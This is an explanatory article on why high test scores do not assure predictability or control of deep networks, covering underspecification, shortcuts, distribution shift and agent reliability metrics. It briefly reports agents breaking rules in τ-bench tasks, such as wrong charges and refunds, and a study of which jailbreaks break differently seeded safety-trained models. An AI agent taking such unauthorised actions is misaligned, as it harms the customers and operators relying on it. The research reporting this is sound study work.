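# Predicting and controlling deep learning systems: why better performance does not assure either, and what knowledge of internals adds

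## What it means to predict or control a trained network

Deep learning is a way of making software in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the software does well on examples. The result is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, called neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the largest networks have many billions of weights. Chatbots, translation services and the vision systems of self-driving cars all run on neural networks. Developers choose the examples and the training procedure, but they do not write the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an output. In almost all cases they do not understand those steps, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

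Developers favour deep learning because it scores well on tests. Anyone who uses a network also needs to predict what it will do and prevent it from doing certain things. High test scores help with both less than one might expect, partly because of how training works.

### Training and testing

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into four components. There is an architecture f(x; θ), which turns an input x into an output by way of the weights θ; a set of examples; an objective L(θ), typically the network's average error over those examples; and a learning rule. In its simplest form the rule is

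θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The weights start at random values. At each step t, the computer calculates the gradient ∇L, which gives how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and η sets the size of the shift. For a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the error in the first stage, pre-training, measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers run pre-training for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples. They then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer.

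Because the objective is an average, training puts little pressure on the network to get rare cases right. A bad mistake on one example in a million adds only a millionth of its loss to the average.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, think "black box" is the wrong name for a deep network, because anyone who has the weights can look at them and at every step of the computation. But it is hard to connect the weights with anything people care about, such as why the network mistook a cat for a dog. Rudner and Toner contrast deep networks with two simpler systems. In an autopilot made of if-then rules (if the nose drops, lift it), an engineer can trace which rule set off which action. A linear model that estimates salary from age and years of schooling has one main number for each input, which shows how the model uses it. In a deep network, each weight interacts with a great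 many others, and no single weight stands for age or schooling.

Developers test a trained network by measuring its average score on examples held back from training. This held-out test detects a network that has merely memorised its training examples. It also estimates the network's score on new inputs, provided they come from the same source as the test examples, in the same proportions. Statisticians call such a source a distribution. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution.

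The condition often fails in ordinary use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the examples of a medical model moved from one hospital to another, a vision system used with a new camera in a new climate, and a language model used under new laws and with new styles of prompt. The gap between the training distribution and the distribution in use adds error beyond that of learning from a limited sample, and testing on more examples from the training distribution will not reveal it. The shift may change only the mix of cases, as when the new hospital treats older patients, or it may change the right answer, as when a new statute alters the correct reply to a legal question. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that on WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts, models trained in one domain consistently had substantially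 lower accuracy in others.

The limits of the training distribution are harder to identify for language models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes this partly to the lack of any natural statistical model of language. A small experiment can draw a clearer boundary than anyone can for a commercial chatbot. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, and adds typos to a chosen share of the words in its inputs. These inputs are clearly out-of-distribution, and the share of misspelt words controls the size of the shift.

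### Performance, reliability, predictability and assured control

Rudner and Toner complain that people in the field use words such as "reliability" loosely or interchangeably. Four terms need fixed meanings.

Performance is a model's average score on a stated set of tasks.

Reliability is how consistently a model behaves across repeated runs, rewordings and faults, measured apart from its average score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for consistency across repeated runs. If an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files or placing orders) succeeds on a share p of its runs at one task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can therefore both score 50% over a hundred tasks but differ in consistency.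 An agent that solves the same fifty tasks on every run has a consistency of 1, while an agent that succeeds on half its runs at every task has a consistency of 0. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a claim of reliability also needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, which stays valid only while those conditions remain materially the same.

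Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a model will do, including when it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as one dimension of reliability and measure it by the agent's own confidence in its answers. The broader definition is more useful because the forecaster may also be a user, an engineer or another program, each with different information.

A system can perform better than another and still be less predictable. Suppose a tourist's phrasebook covers two hundred sentences, perhaps one in twenty of those the tourist wants to say. The tourist knows before opening it that it will help with ordering coffee but not with describing a rash to a pharmacist. A friend has a translation app that gets 99 sentences in 100 right. In the hundredth it drops the word "not", and nothing about the sentence gives any warning. The app performs much better than the phrasebook but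 is much less predictable, which could matter a good deal at the pharmacy. Predictability alone doesn't make a system good, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out.

Leading AI systems look more like the app. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, calls their abilities "jagged" because they answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Individual gaps may close with the next model, but such gaps were hard to forecast because how hard a task seems to a person was a poor guide to where they lay.

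Assured control is justified confidence that a model will stay within stated limits on every input in a stated range. The idea has a long history outside AI. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must show that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is safe with text-only inputs from internal data sources when used by authorised employees. That claim does not cover images or other users. Another example adds a fallback, in which the system halts or hands over to a human when it detects that it has left its range, so the fallback depends on reliable detection.

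### Average-case and every-case claims

The claim that a network performs well differs in logical form from the claim that control of it is assured. Below, f is the network, P is a distribution of inputs, R is a range of inputs, and B is a set of forbidden outputs.

Average-case: for an input x drawn at random from P, the probability that f(x) is right is at least 0.99.

Every-case: for every input x in R, f(x) is not in B.

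Neither high accuracy nor never producing an output in B implies the other. A network that returns a blank page for every input never produces an output in B, but it gets nothing right. A network that is right 99% of the time on inputs drawn from P may still produce an output in B in the remaining 1%, or on inputs that P never yields.

Every-case and average-case claims also need different evidence. A single bad output refutes an every-case claim but hardly changes an average. Random testing supports an average-case claim well. If 10,000 independent draws from P show no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under P is below about 3 in 10,000. For a service that handles a billion requests, that could still mean 300,000 failures. Random testing also gives no protection against someone who searches for bad inputs, because that person is not drawing at random from P.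 To support an every-case claim, someone must check every input in R or find an argument about how the network computes that covers them all. Checking every input is infeasible for text, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible twenty-word prompts.

Even in a well-defined engineering problem, a network's worst failure can be much worse than any that testing finds. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) studied neural networks that decide how much each power station on a grid should generate to meet demand cheaply without breaking the grid's physical limits. They used optimisation to find the provably worst violation of those limits over the whole input range. It was up to ten times larger than the worst that conventional methods had found, and it lay at the boundaries of the range on which the network had trained. Training on a wider range than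 the guarantee covered reduced the worst violation.

A proof about a network can cover its average behavior rather than every case. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), for example, proposes proving that, for a random pair of nearby inputs from a distribution, the network violates a stated property with probability at most ε. Safety engineering also sometimes sets a tolerable rate of failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A low enough rate may be sufficient if conditions don't change and nobody is searching for the exceptions. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

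Most theoretical work on learning concerns averages too. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) notes that statistical machine learning often treats its data as independent draws from one distribution. Simon and colleagues, describing the theory they see emerging, prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds. Focusing on averages is a sensible way to make progress in a young science, but claims about every case then depend largely on other methods.

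### New inputs, new tasks, new models

Predictions also differ in whether they cover new inputs, new tasks or new models. Suppose an engineer discovers that the translation app tends to drop "not" from sentences that contain two negatives. She might predict errors on double negatives that nobody has typed in yet (new inputs). She might predict that the same network will also drop negatives when a user asks it to summarise a contract (a new task). Or she might predict the same fault in next year's version and in a competitor's app (new models).

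Each of these needs its own support. A prediction about new inputs may hold in-distribution and fail outside it. A network that has had further training counts as a new model, since its weights have changed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that when developers update a model after release, the old test results describe an earlier version. They also warn that an intervention that steers one model on one task may not work on another model or in another setting. Sharkey and colleagues likewise distinguish predicting how a model will act in a novel situation from predicting which capabilities will appear during training.

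### Parts inside the network

A test score depends only on a network's outputs. Two networks can give the same outputs on a test even if one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails outside the test. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. They have unusually good access to these computations because they can record and alter every number in the network as it runs.

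Activations are the numbers that a part of the network produces while it processes an input. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A neuron might have a high activation at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, but few neurons are this specific, and many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that correspond to one concept and influence what the network does. A feature is frequently a single direction in the space of activations.

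An attention head moves information between positions in a text. It is part of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a head might carry the information that "keys" is plural to the place where the network chooses between "is" and "are". Each head adds its result to a running total that later parts take as input, so researchers can study each head's contribution separately.

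A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers think carries out a particular computation. A well-known example, the induction circuit, consists of two attention heads. If "Marta Kowalska" has appeared once in a text, the circuit makes "Kowalska" a more likely continuation the next time "Marta" appears. The earlier head adds information about the preceding word to each word's representation. The later head uses that information to find the word that followed "Marta" and copies it.

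Ablation means disabling a part of the network to see how the output changes. A researcher might replace one head's contribution with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and check whether the model still completes Marta's surname. If it no longer does, the head played some role. The result is less conclusive if the model still completes the name, because other parts may have compensated.

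A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues count probing as mechanistic evidence only when someone then alters those activations and observes the effect.

How much all this could help with prediction depends on the kind of prediction wanted. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as more precise control. Read strictly, "arbitrary inputs" means every input, which is a very high standard. Barez and colleagues add that locating a mechanism and confirming by intervention that it matters does not automatically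 give reliable control over the behaviour. A person may know a model's test scores, past outputs, training, activations or weights. It remains an open question which of these can be used to make justified predictions about the average or about every case, and for new inputs, new tasks or new models.

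## Why models with equal test scores behave differently elsewhere

A held-out test score is often all anyone knows about a network, but one training procedure can produce many networks that have equal test scores and behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

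### How training leaves the choice open

Let F be the set of all functions that an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. The error of a function f on the training distribution P is

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

This error is the average, over examples (x, y) drawn from P, of a loss ℓ that measures how far f(x) is from the right answer y. Some functions in F have an error at or very near the lowest that the procedure can reach. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of these functions and call them "risk-equivalent" because their errors are practically equal.

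Training and testing both use examples from P, and developers keep the model that does best. This process does not distinguish between members of F*, so which one training produces depends on incidental details, such as the random starting values of the weights and the order of the training examples. Both usually depend on the random seed, a number that sets the starting point of the random number generator.

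Suppose two thermometers hang side by side in a room, and a model predicts the room's temperature from their readings, x1 and x2, as w1·x1 + w2·x2. In every training example both readings equal the right answer, so every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 1 fits the training data perfectly. Then somebody moves one thermometer outdoors, and the readings become x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The weights (1, 0) now predict 1, (0, 1) predict −1, and (½, ½) predict 0.

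The random starting weights fully determine which answer a training run will give on the new readings. The squared error is proportional to (w1 + w2 − 1)², so its gradient is the same for both weights, and each training step shifts both by the same amount. Training therefore never changes the difference w1 − w2, which is the model's output on the new readings. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3) and gives 0.4. A run that starts at (−0.2, 0.5) ends at (0.15, 0.85) and gives −0.7. Training on one example with different readings and the right answer would settle the weights, but a million more examples with matching readings or a larger held-out test would not.

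Models that fit the same data equally well can make different predictions even when their form is exactly right. D'Amour and colleagues simulate an epidemic in which infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. With β = 0.5 and D = 5 the growth rate is 0.3 a day, and with β = 0.35 and D = 20 it is also 0.3. Yet at the peak, about 23% of the population is infected with the first disease and about 58% with the second. In their simulation, two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The fit depended on the value of D at which the computer started its search.

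Deep networks with equal test scores are especially likely to behave differently elsewhere because they often have more weights than training examples. The examples then cannot determine all the weights, much as one equation cannot determine two unknowns.

### Fifty copies of one image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in real systems by training the same model many times, changing only the seed or a similarly minor detail. After confirming that the copies scored nearly equally on the ordinary test, they compared them on a different kind of input. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a separate set of about 300 million images, and ran its final stage of training on ImageNet 30 times. They then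 compared the copies of each network on heavily distorted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
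| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated images the spread was about twenty times larger. A copy one standard deviation above the mean got about 22% right, and a copy one below it got about 17%. ImageNet scores did not clearly predict which copies would do well on the distorted images, although 50 models are too few to rule out a weak relationship. The spread was much smaller for brightness changes and for ObjectNet, so the seed matters far more for some shifts than for others. Even with similar average scores, two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

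The fall in mean accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7% could happen even if every seed led to the same model, so it is not itself a sign of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues attribute many such failures to a structural conflict between training and use. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use them, and it then fails on patients whom no doctor has yet examined. Changing the seed will not fix this, because every model in F* relies on the ink. When the problem is underspecification, by contrast, F* may contain a model that behaves well, but the ordinary test cannot identify it.

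The same study includes a medical case that is less dramatic but closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network, meaning they trained an existing model further on a narrower task, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The researchers then checked whether the probabilities given by two of the copies matched actual rates of disease, so that, for example, 30% of patients given a 30% probability had it. The two copies had closely matching results for each of the four familiar camera types but markedly different results for the new one. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the extra variation.

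### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes the answer right. The Waterbirds image set was made to test for one. Most of its water birds appear against water and most of its land birds against land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that a network with high average accuracy was right only 57.3% of the time on the group it handled worst. Giving more weight in training to the images that break the pattern raised this to 80.8%. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other shortcuts, including textures in images, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb in medical records.

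Some shortcuts come from a structural conflict, as with the ink. Others are one of several equally good solutions, and the random seed can affect how much a model relies on them. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, from five seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times to identify which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then used sentences where grammar alone determines the answer to measure how closely each model's preference for "she" or "he" followed the actual share of women in a profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relationship with accuracy. Models could therefore score well on this task without relying strongly on the stereotype.

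### Does the effect persist in larger language models?

BERT is small and old by current standards. Later work has repeated pretraining with newer designs, though rarely at great size, because each repetition costs as much as the original. (Variation between repeated runs of one finished model is a separate matter.)

Average scores are close. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation across random seeds of only about 0.008 in the final error of models with 300 million parameters (weights). Changing only the starting weights or only the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both.

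Models with similar accuracy can still answer individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Apart from two outlying runs whose error had spiked during training, models of the same size generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But the answers of models with different random seeds agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small performed no better than chance on several of the harder tests.

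This kind of disagreement also arises when only the fine-tuning seeds differ. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned copies of one model that both score 60% but share only 20% of their predictions. Two models that are each right on 60% of questions must both be right on at least 20%, so they cannot share fewer predictions than this.

Some evidence suggests that larger models differ less from seed to seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models moved closer together again late in training, but smaller ones never did. Models also agreed more on common words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives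 Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a model on artificial strings before text helps. At 3 billion parameters, the effect had the same direction under all three seeds for every category of downstream task. Only word-for-word recall varied, improving under two seeds and worsening slightly under the third. These results are category averages, so individual answers may still have differed.

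Models pretrained with different seeds still behave differently after safety training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' per-prompt refusal rates correlate at 0.984 within one pretraining run but at 0.811 across pretraining seeds.

The most direct evidence on what happens after fine-tuning comes from an experiment in a small artificial world. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 six-layer transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data identified cities only by code numbers and never included their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either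 all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the shifted test mixed cities from the two regions.

The models' final pretraining errors all fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. The 27 models with the lowest pretraining error included just two of those 15, about as many as a random choice would. Accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind was also a poor predictor of mixed-test accuracy, since models that failed the mixed test did as well on familiar questions as models that passed it. The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, except for models near the borderline.

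Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' activations. In a separate version of the set-up, supplying the cities' true coordinates throughout training raised accuracy on the mixed test from 0.17 to 0.90, but supplying coordinates shuffled among the cities gave no improvement. Training two poor models to reproduce a good model's activations raised their scores from the floor to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to copy the good model's outputs left them at the floor, even though the outputs became more alike. So two models can agree on most outputs and still learn very different things from the same further training.

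A simple probe of the activations, taken before any fine-tuning, ranked seven of the 15 best models in its top tenth, compared with two for pretraining error. The probe was the better predictor but still far from reliable, and most of the study's evidence comes from artificial data. Yang and Park repeated one part with ordinary language models of 160 million and 410 million parameters. At the smaller size, copying a strong model's activations raised a weak model's accuracy on shifted questions from 0.256 to 0.403.

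### When accuracy does carry over

Still, there is strong evidence that a model's test score often helps predict its performance elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern deep networks, and plotted their accuracy on the training distribution against their accuracy on a shifted one. After a standard rescaling of the axes, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models when the shift was from CIFAR-10, a popular set of small images, to a newer set collected in the same way. For satellite photographs from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Models usually lost accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount. Making a model larger or training it for longer moved it along the same line.

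Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which such a line must appear. There are two classes of input, each a round cloud of points in a space of d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and it also moves their centres in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, they prove that

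Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and supplies the rescaling. If α/γ is 0.7, an original accuracy of 90% becomes about 82%, and 99% becomes about 95%. The random movement hardly matters because, in a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whichever direction the classifier relies on. The error in the formula shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

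The proof assumes that the shift is unrelated to the particular classifier. If someone chooses a shift to exploit a classifier's weak direction, the line may no longer hold. The thermometers show how much the choice of shift matters. Moving one outdoors changes x1 − x2, the quantity on which the tied models disagree. A shift that changed both readings by the same amount would have left all the models perfect.

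The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can also fail without an adversary. Camelyon17 is a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to say whether an image contains a tumour. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, or chance, to 95% at a new one. Large differences remained after they averaged each kind of model over ten runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. The relationship was also weak when plain random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images (R² = 0.44), but much stronger when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images (R² = 0.93). *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that fitting wrongly labelled training examples also broke the relationship when the data contained a shortcut, and that stopping training earlier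 restored it.

Even where the line holds, seeds can matter, because the line is fitted to models of widely different quality, while the seed experiments compare models of equal quality. If shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across a large set of models, individual models could scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and R² would still be 0.99. In the results from D'Amour and colleagues, BiT beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on every shifted test in the table, so choosing by ImageNet score gave the better network. But among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, the ImageNet score didn't help to choose the copy that would do best on pixelated images.

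Forecasting with the line requires knowing that it holds for the shift in question, and there may not yet be labelled examples from the new distribution to check this. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial solution. Where accuracy followed a tight line, the rate at which pairs of networks agreed followed nearly the same line, and where the accuracy relationship was weak, so was the relationship for agreement. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a hospital with several networks and a stack of undiagnosed scans could check whether the line is likely to hold and estimate the networks' average accuracy.

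An average can still be a poor guide to particular groups of patients. Suppose model A beats model B at one hospital. At a second hospital, A is right for 94% of the typical patients and B for 88%, but for the remaining tenth A is right only 40% of the time and B 70%. A is still more accurate overall, by 88.6% to 86.2%, so the ranking from the first hospital seems to have carried over. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging over mixed examples in this way can produce the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data. Their search method finds coherent subsets of the shifted data on which the usual relationship fails. The method looks for failures, so it cannot show that a typical subset behaves this way, but the subsets can be large. According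 to *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an account of the research from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

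## How reliability has moved as accuracy has risen

A trained model can behave differently when given the same task twice. Some of this variation is deliberate, because language models usually choose each next word partly at random. Some comes from the hardware, because a server's workload can change the order of steps in a calculation and therefore how the results round. If someone asks an agent to rebook a flight, its average performance over many runs doesn't tell them how that particular run will go.

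### Two agents with 80% accuracy

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and both succeed on 80% of their runs. Agent A always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the other two. Agent B solves every task on four runs in five, with the failures falling at random. To score outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues average their formula over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

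where p_t is the share of runs on which the agent solves task t. Agent A has a consistency of 1, and Agent B has a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. No agent with 80% accuracy can score lower than this, because the average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their average.

Agent B has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of completing any given task five times in a row. Agent A always completes eight of the tasks and always fails the other two, so its owner can give those two to someone else. Agent B is better if somebody can check each result and try again, because it has a 99.97% chance of solving any given task at least once in five attempts, while Agent A will never solve its two hard ones.

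Real agents fall between these extremes. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, cites an early result from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. GPT-4o passed 60% of the tasks on a single run, but only 25% on all of eight runs. The second figure would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had a 60% chance of passing each task on every run, and 60% if it had always passed the same tasks.

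Developers have begun to publish repeated-run scores of this kind. OpenAI reported that, in a test on spreadsheets and reports, its GPT-6.2 Astra model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Its average accuracy over those attempts could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed every attempt at the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

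A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With K independent runs per task, the formula overestimates consistency by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. With five runs per task, Agent B would typically score about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

### Robustness, confidence and harm

Consistency also covers how an agent reaches its result. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's runs by the types of action it takes, the order of those actions, and what each run costs. An agent that costs a few cents on one run and several dollars on the next is hard to budget for, even if it succeeds both times.

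Robustness here is accuracy under a disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9. The other disturbances are faults, such as a search tool timing out, and format changes that preserve meaning, such as a database changing how it writes dates.

For predictability, each agent rates its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration measures whether those ratings match its success rate. The researchers sort the N results into groups by confidence and calculate

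calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) |y_b − c_b|

where group b contains n_b results, with a success rate of y_b and a mean confidence of c_b. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it has succeeded. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence, so an agent that guesses scores about 0.5.

An agent can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. If an agent with 80% accuracy reports 80% confidence after every run, its calibration is perfect, but its ratings do not help users find the failures. If it instead reports 95% after every success and 85% after every failure, its calibration drops to 0.79 because it is far too confident about its failures. But its discrimination is perfect, and a user who rechecks every run rated below 90% will catch every failure.

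Rabanser and colleagues also use the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). It combines calibration and discrimination, and it is the only measure of predictability in their overall reliability score. The first version of the agent scores 0.84 and the second 0.85, although only the second gives its user a way to find the failures.

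The safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers, the share of tasks on which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does one with high-severity violations on 1%. Rabanser and colleagues also report the two components separately, which is more informative than their product alone.

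### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was not included. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and work with files. They also attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the ones left after an earlier check found errors in 24 of the original 50.

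Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. They also tried five rewordings of each task, injected faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools and data. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, and they varied a good deal between measures.

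| Measure | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Still low, with no dependable gain across both tests |
| Robustness to faults and format changes | Little room to improve, since most models already score near the maximum |
| Robustness to rewording | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Noticeably better |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench, but flat on GAIA and worse for some of the newest models |
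| Rule violations (τ-bench) | Markedly fewer; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |

Oddly, models handle a broken tool better than a reworded request. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the faults and format changes that agents meet in practice, so the high scores may partly reflect easy tests.

Some of the improvement in calibration could come from accuracy alone. If an agent always claims 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, its calibration error falls from 30 points to 5, even though it is no better at recognising its failures. This would fit the results on GAIA, where calibration improved and discrimination didn't.

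Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a model that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency on it. If the model improves to solving the task half the time, its score falls to 0. On most models, the agents chose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order.

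Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Almost every agent was more predictable on the 26 verified τ-bench tasks than on the full set. An agent that solves a task and confidently says so will appear overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not improve as dependably, so a faulty answer key does not explain the low consistency.

In a well-known 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues argued that larger and more instructable language models become less reliable. Rabanser and colleagues later found a small overall gain in reliability, with some measures improving and others staying the same.

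### Do repeated runs reveal mistakes?

Mehta examined whether inconsistency could serve as a warning. He built agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 3 Pro and ran each one ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from more than one document. The agents could search for a document, open it or answer. Across the ten runs of a question, the average number of different action sequences ranged from 2.3 for Claude to 4.2 for Llama.

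Depending on the model, agents were 82% to 87% accurate on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% accurate where they used four or more. Much of this gap arises because hard questions lead agents both to use more sequences and to make more mistakes. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship weakened but remained statistically significant for three of the models. It disappeared for Claude, perhaps because Claude was both consistent and correct on 68% of the questions, which left little variation to explain.

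Agreement between runs predicted the agents' mistakes better than their stated confidence did. On 100 questions with three of the models, measures of agreement had a discrimination of 0.65 to 0.74, while stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55, roughly what guessing would achieve. Combining the two signals did not help.

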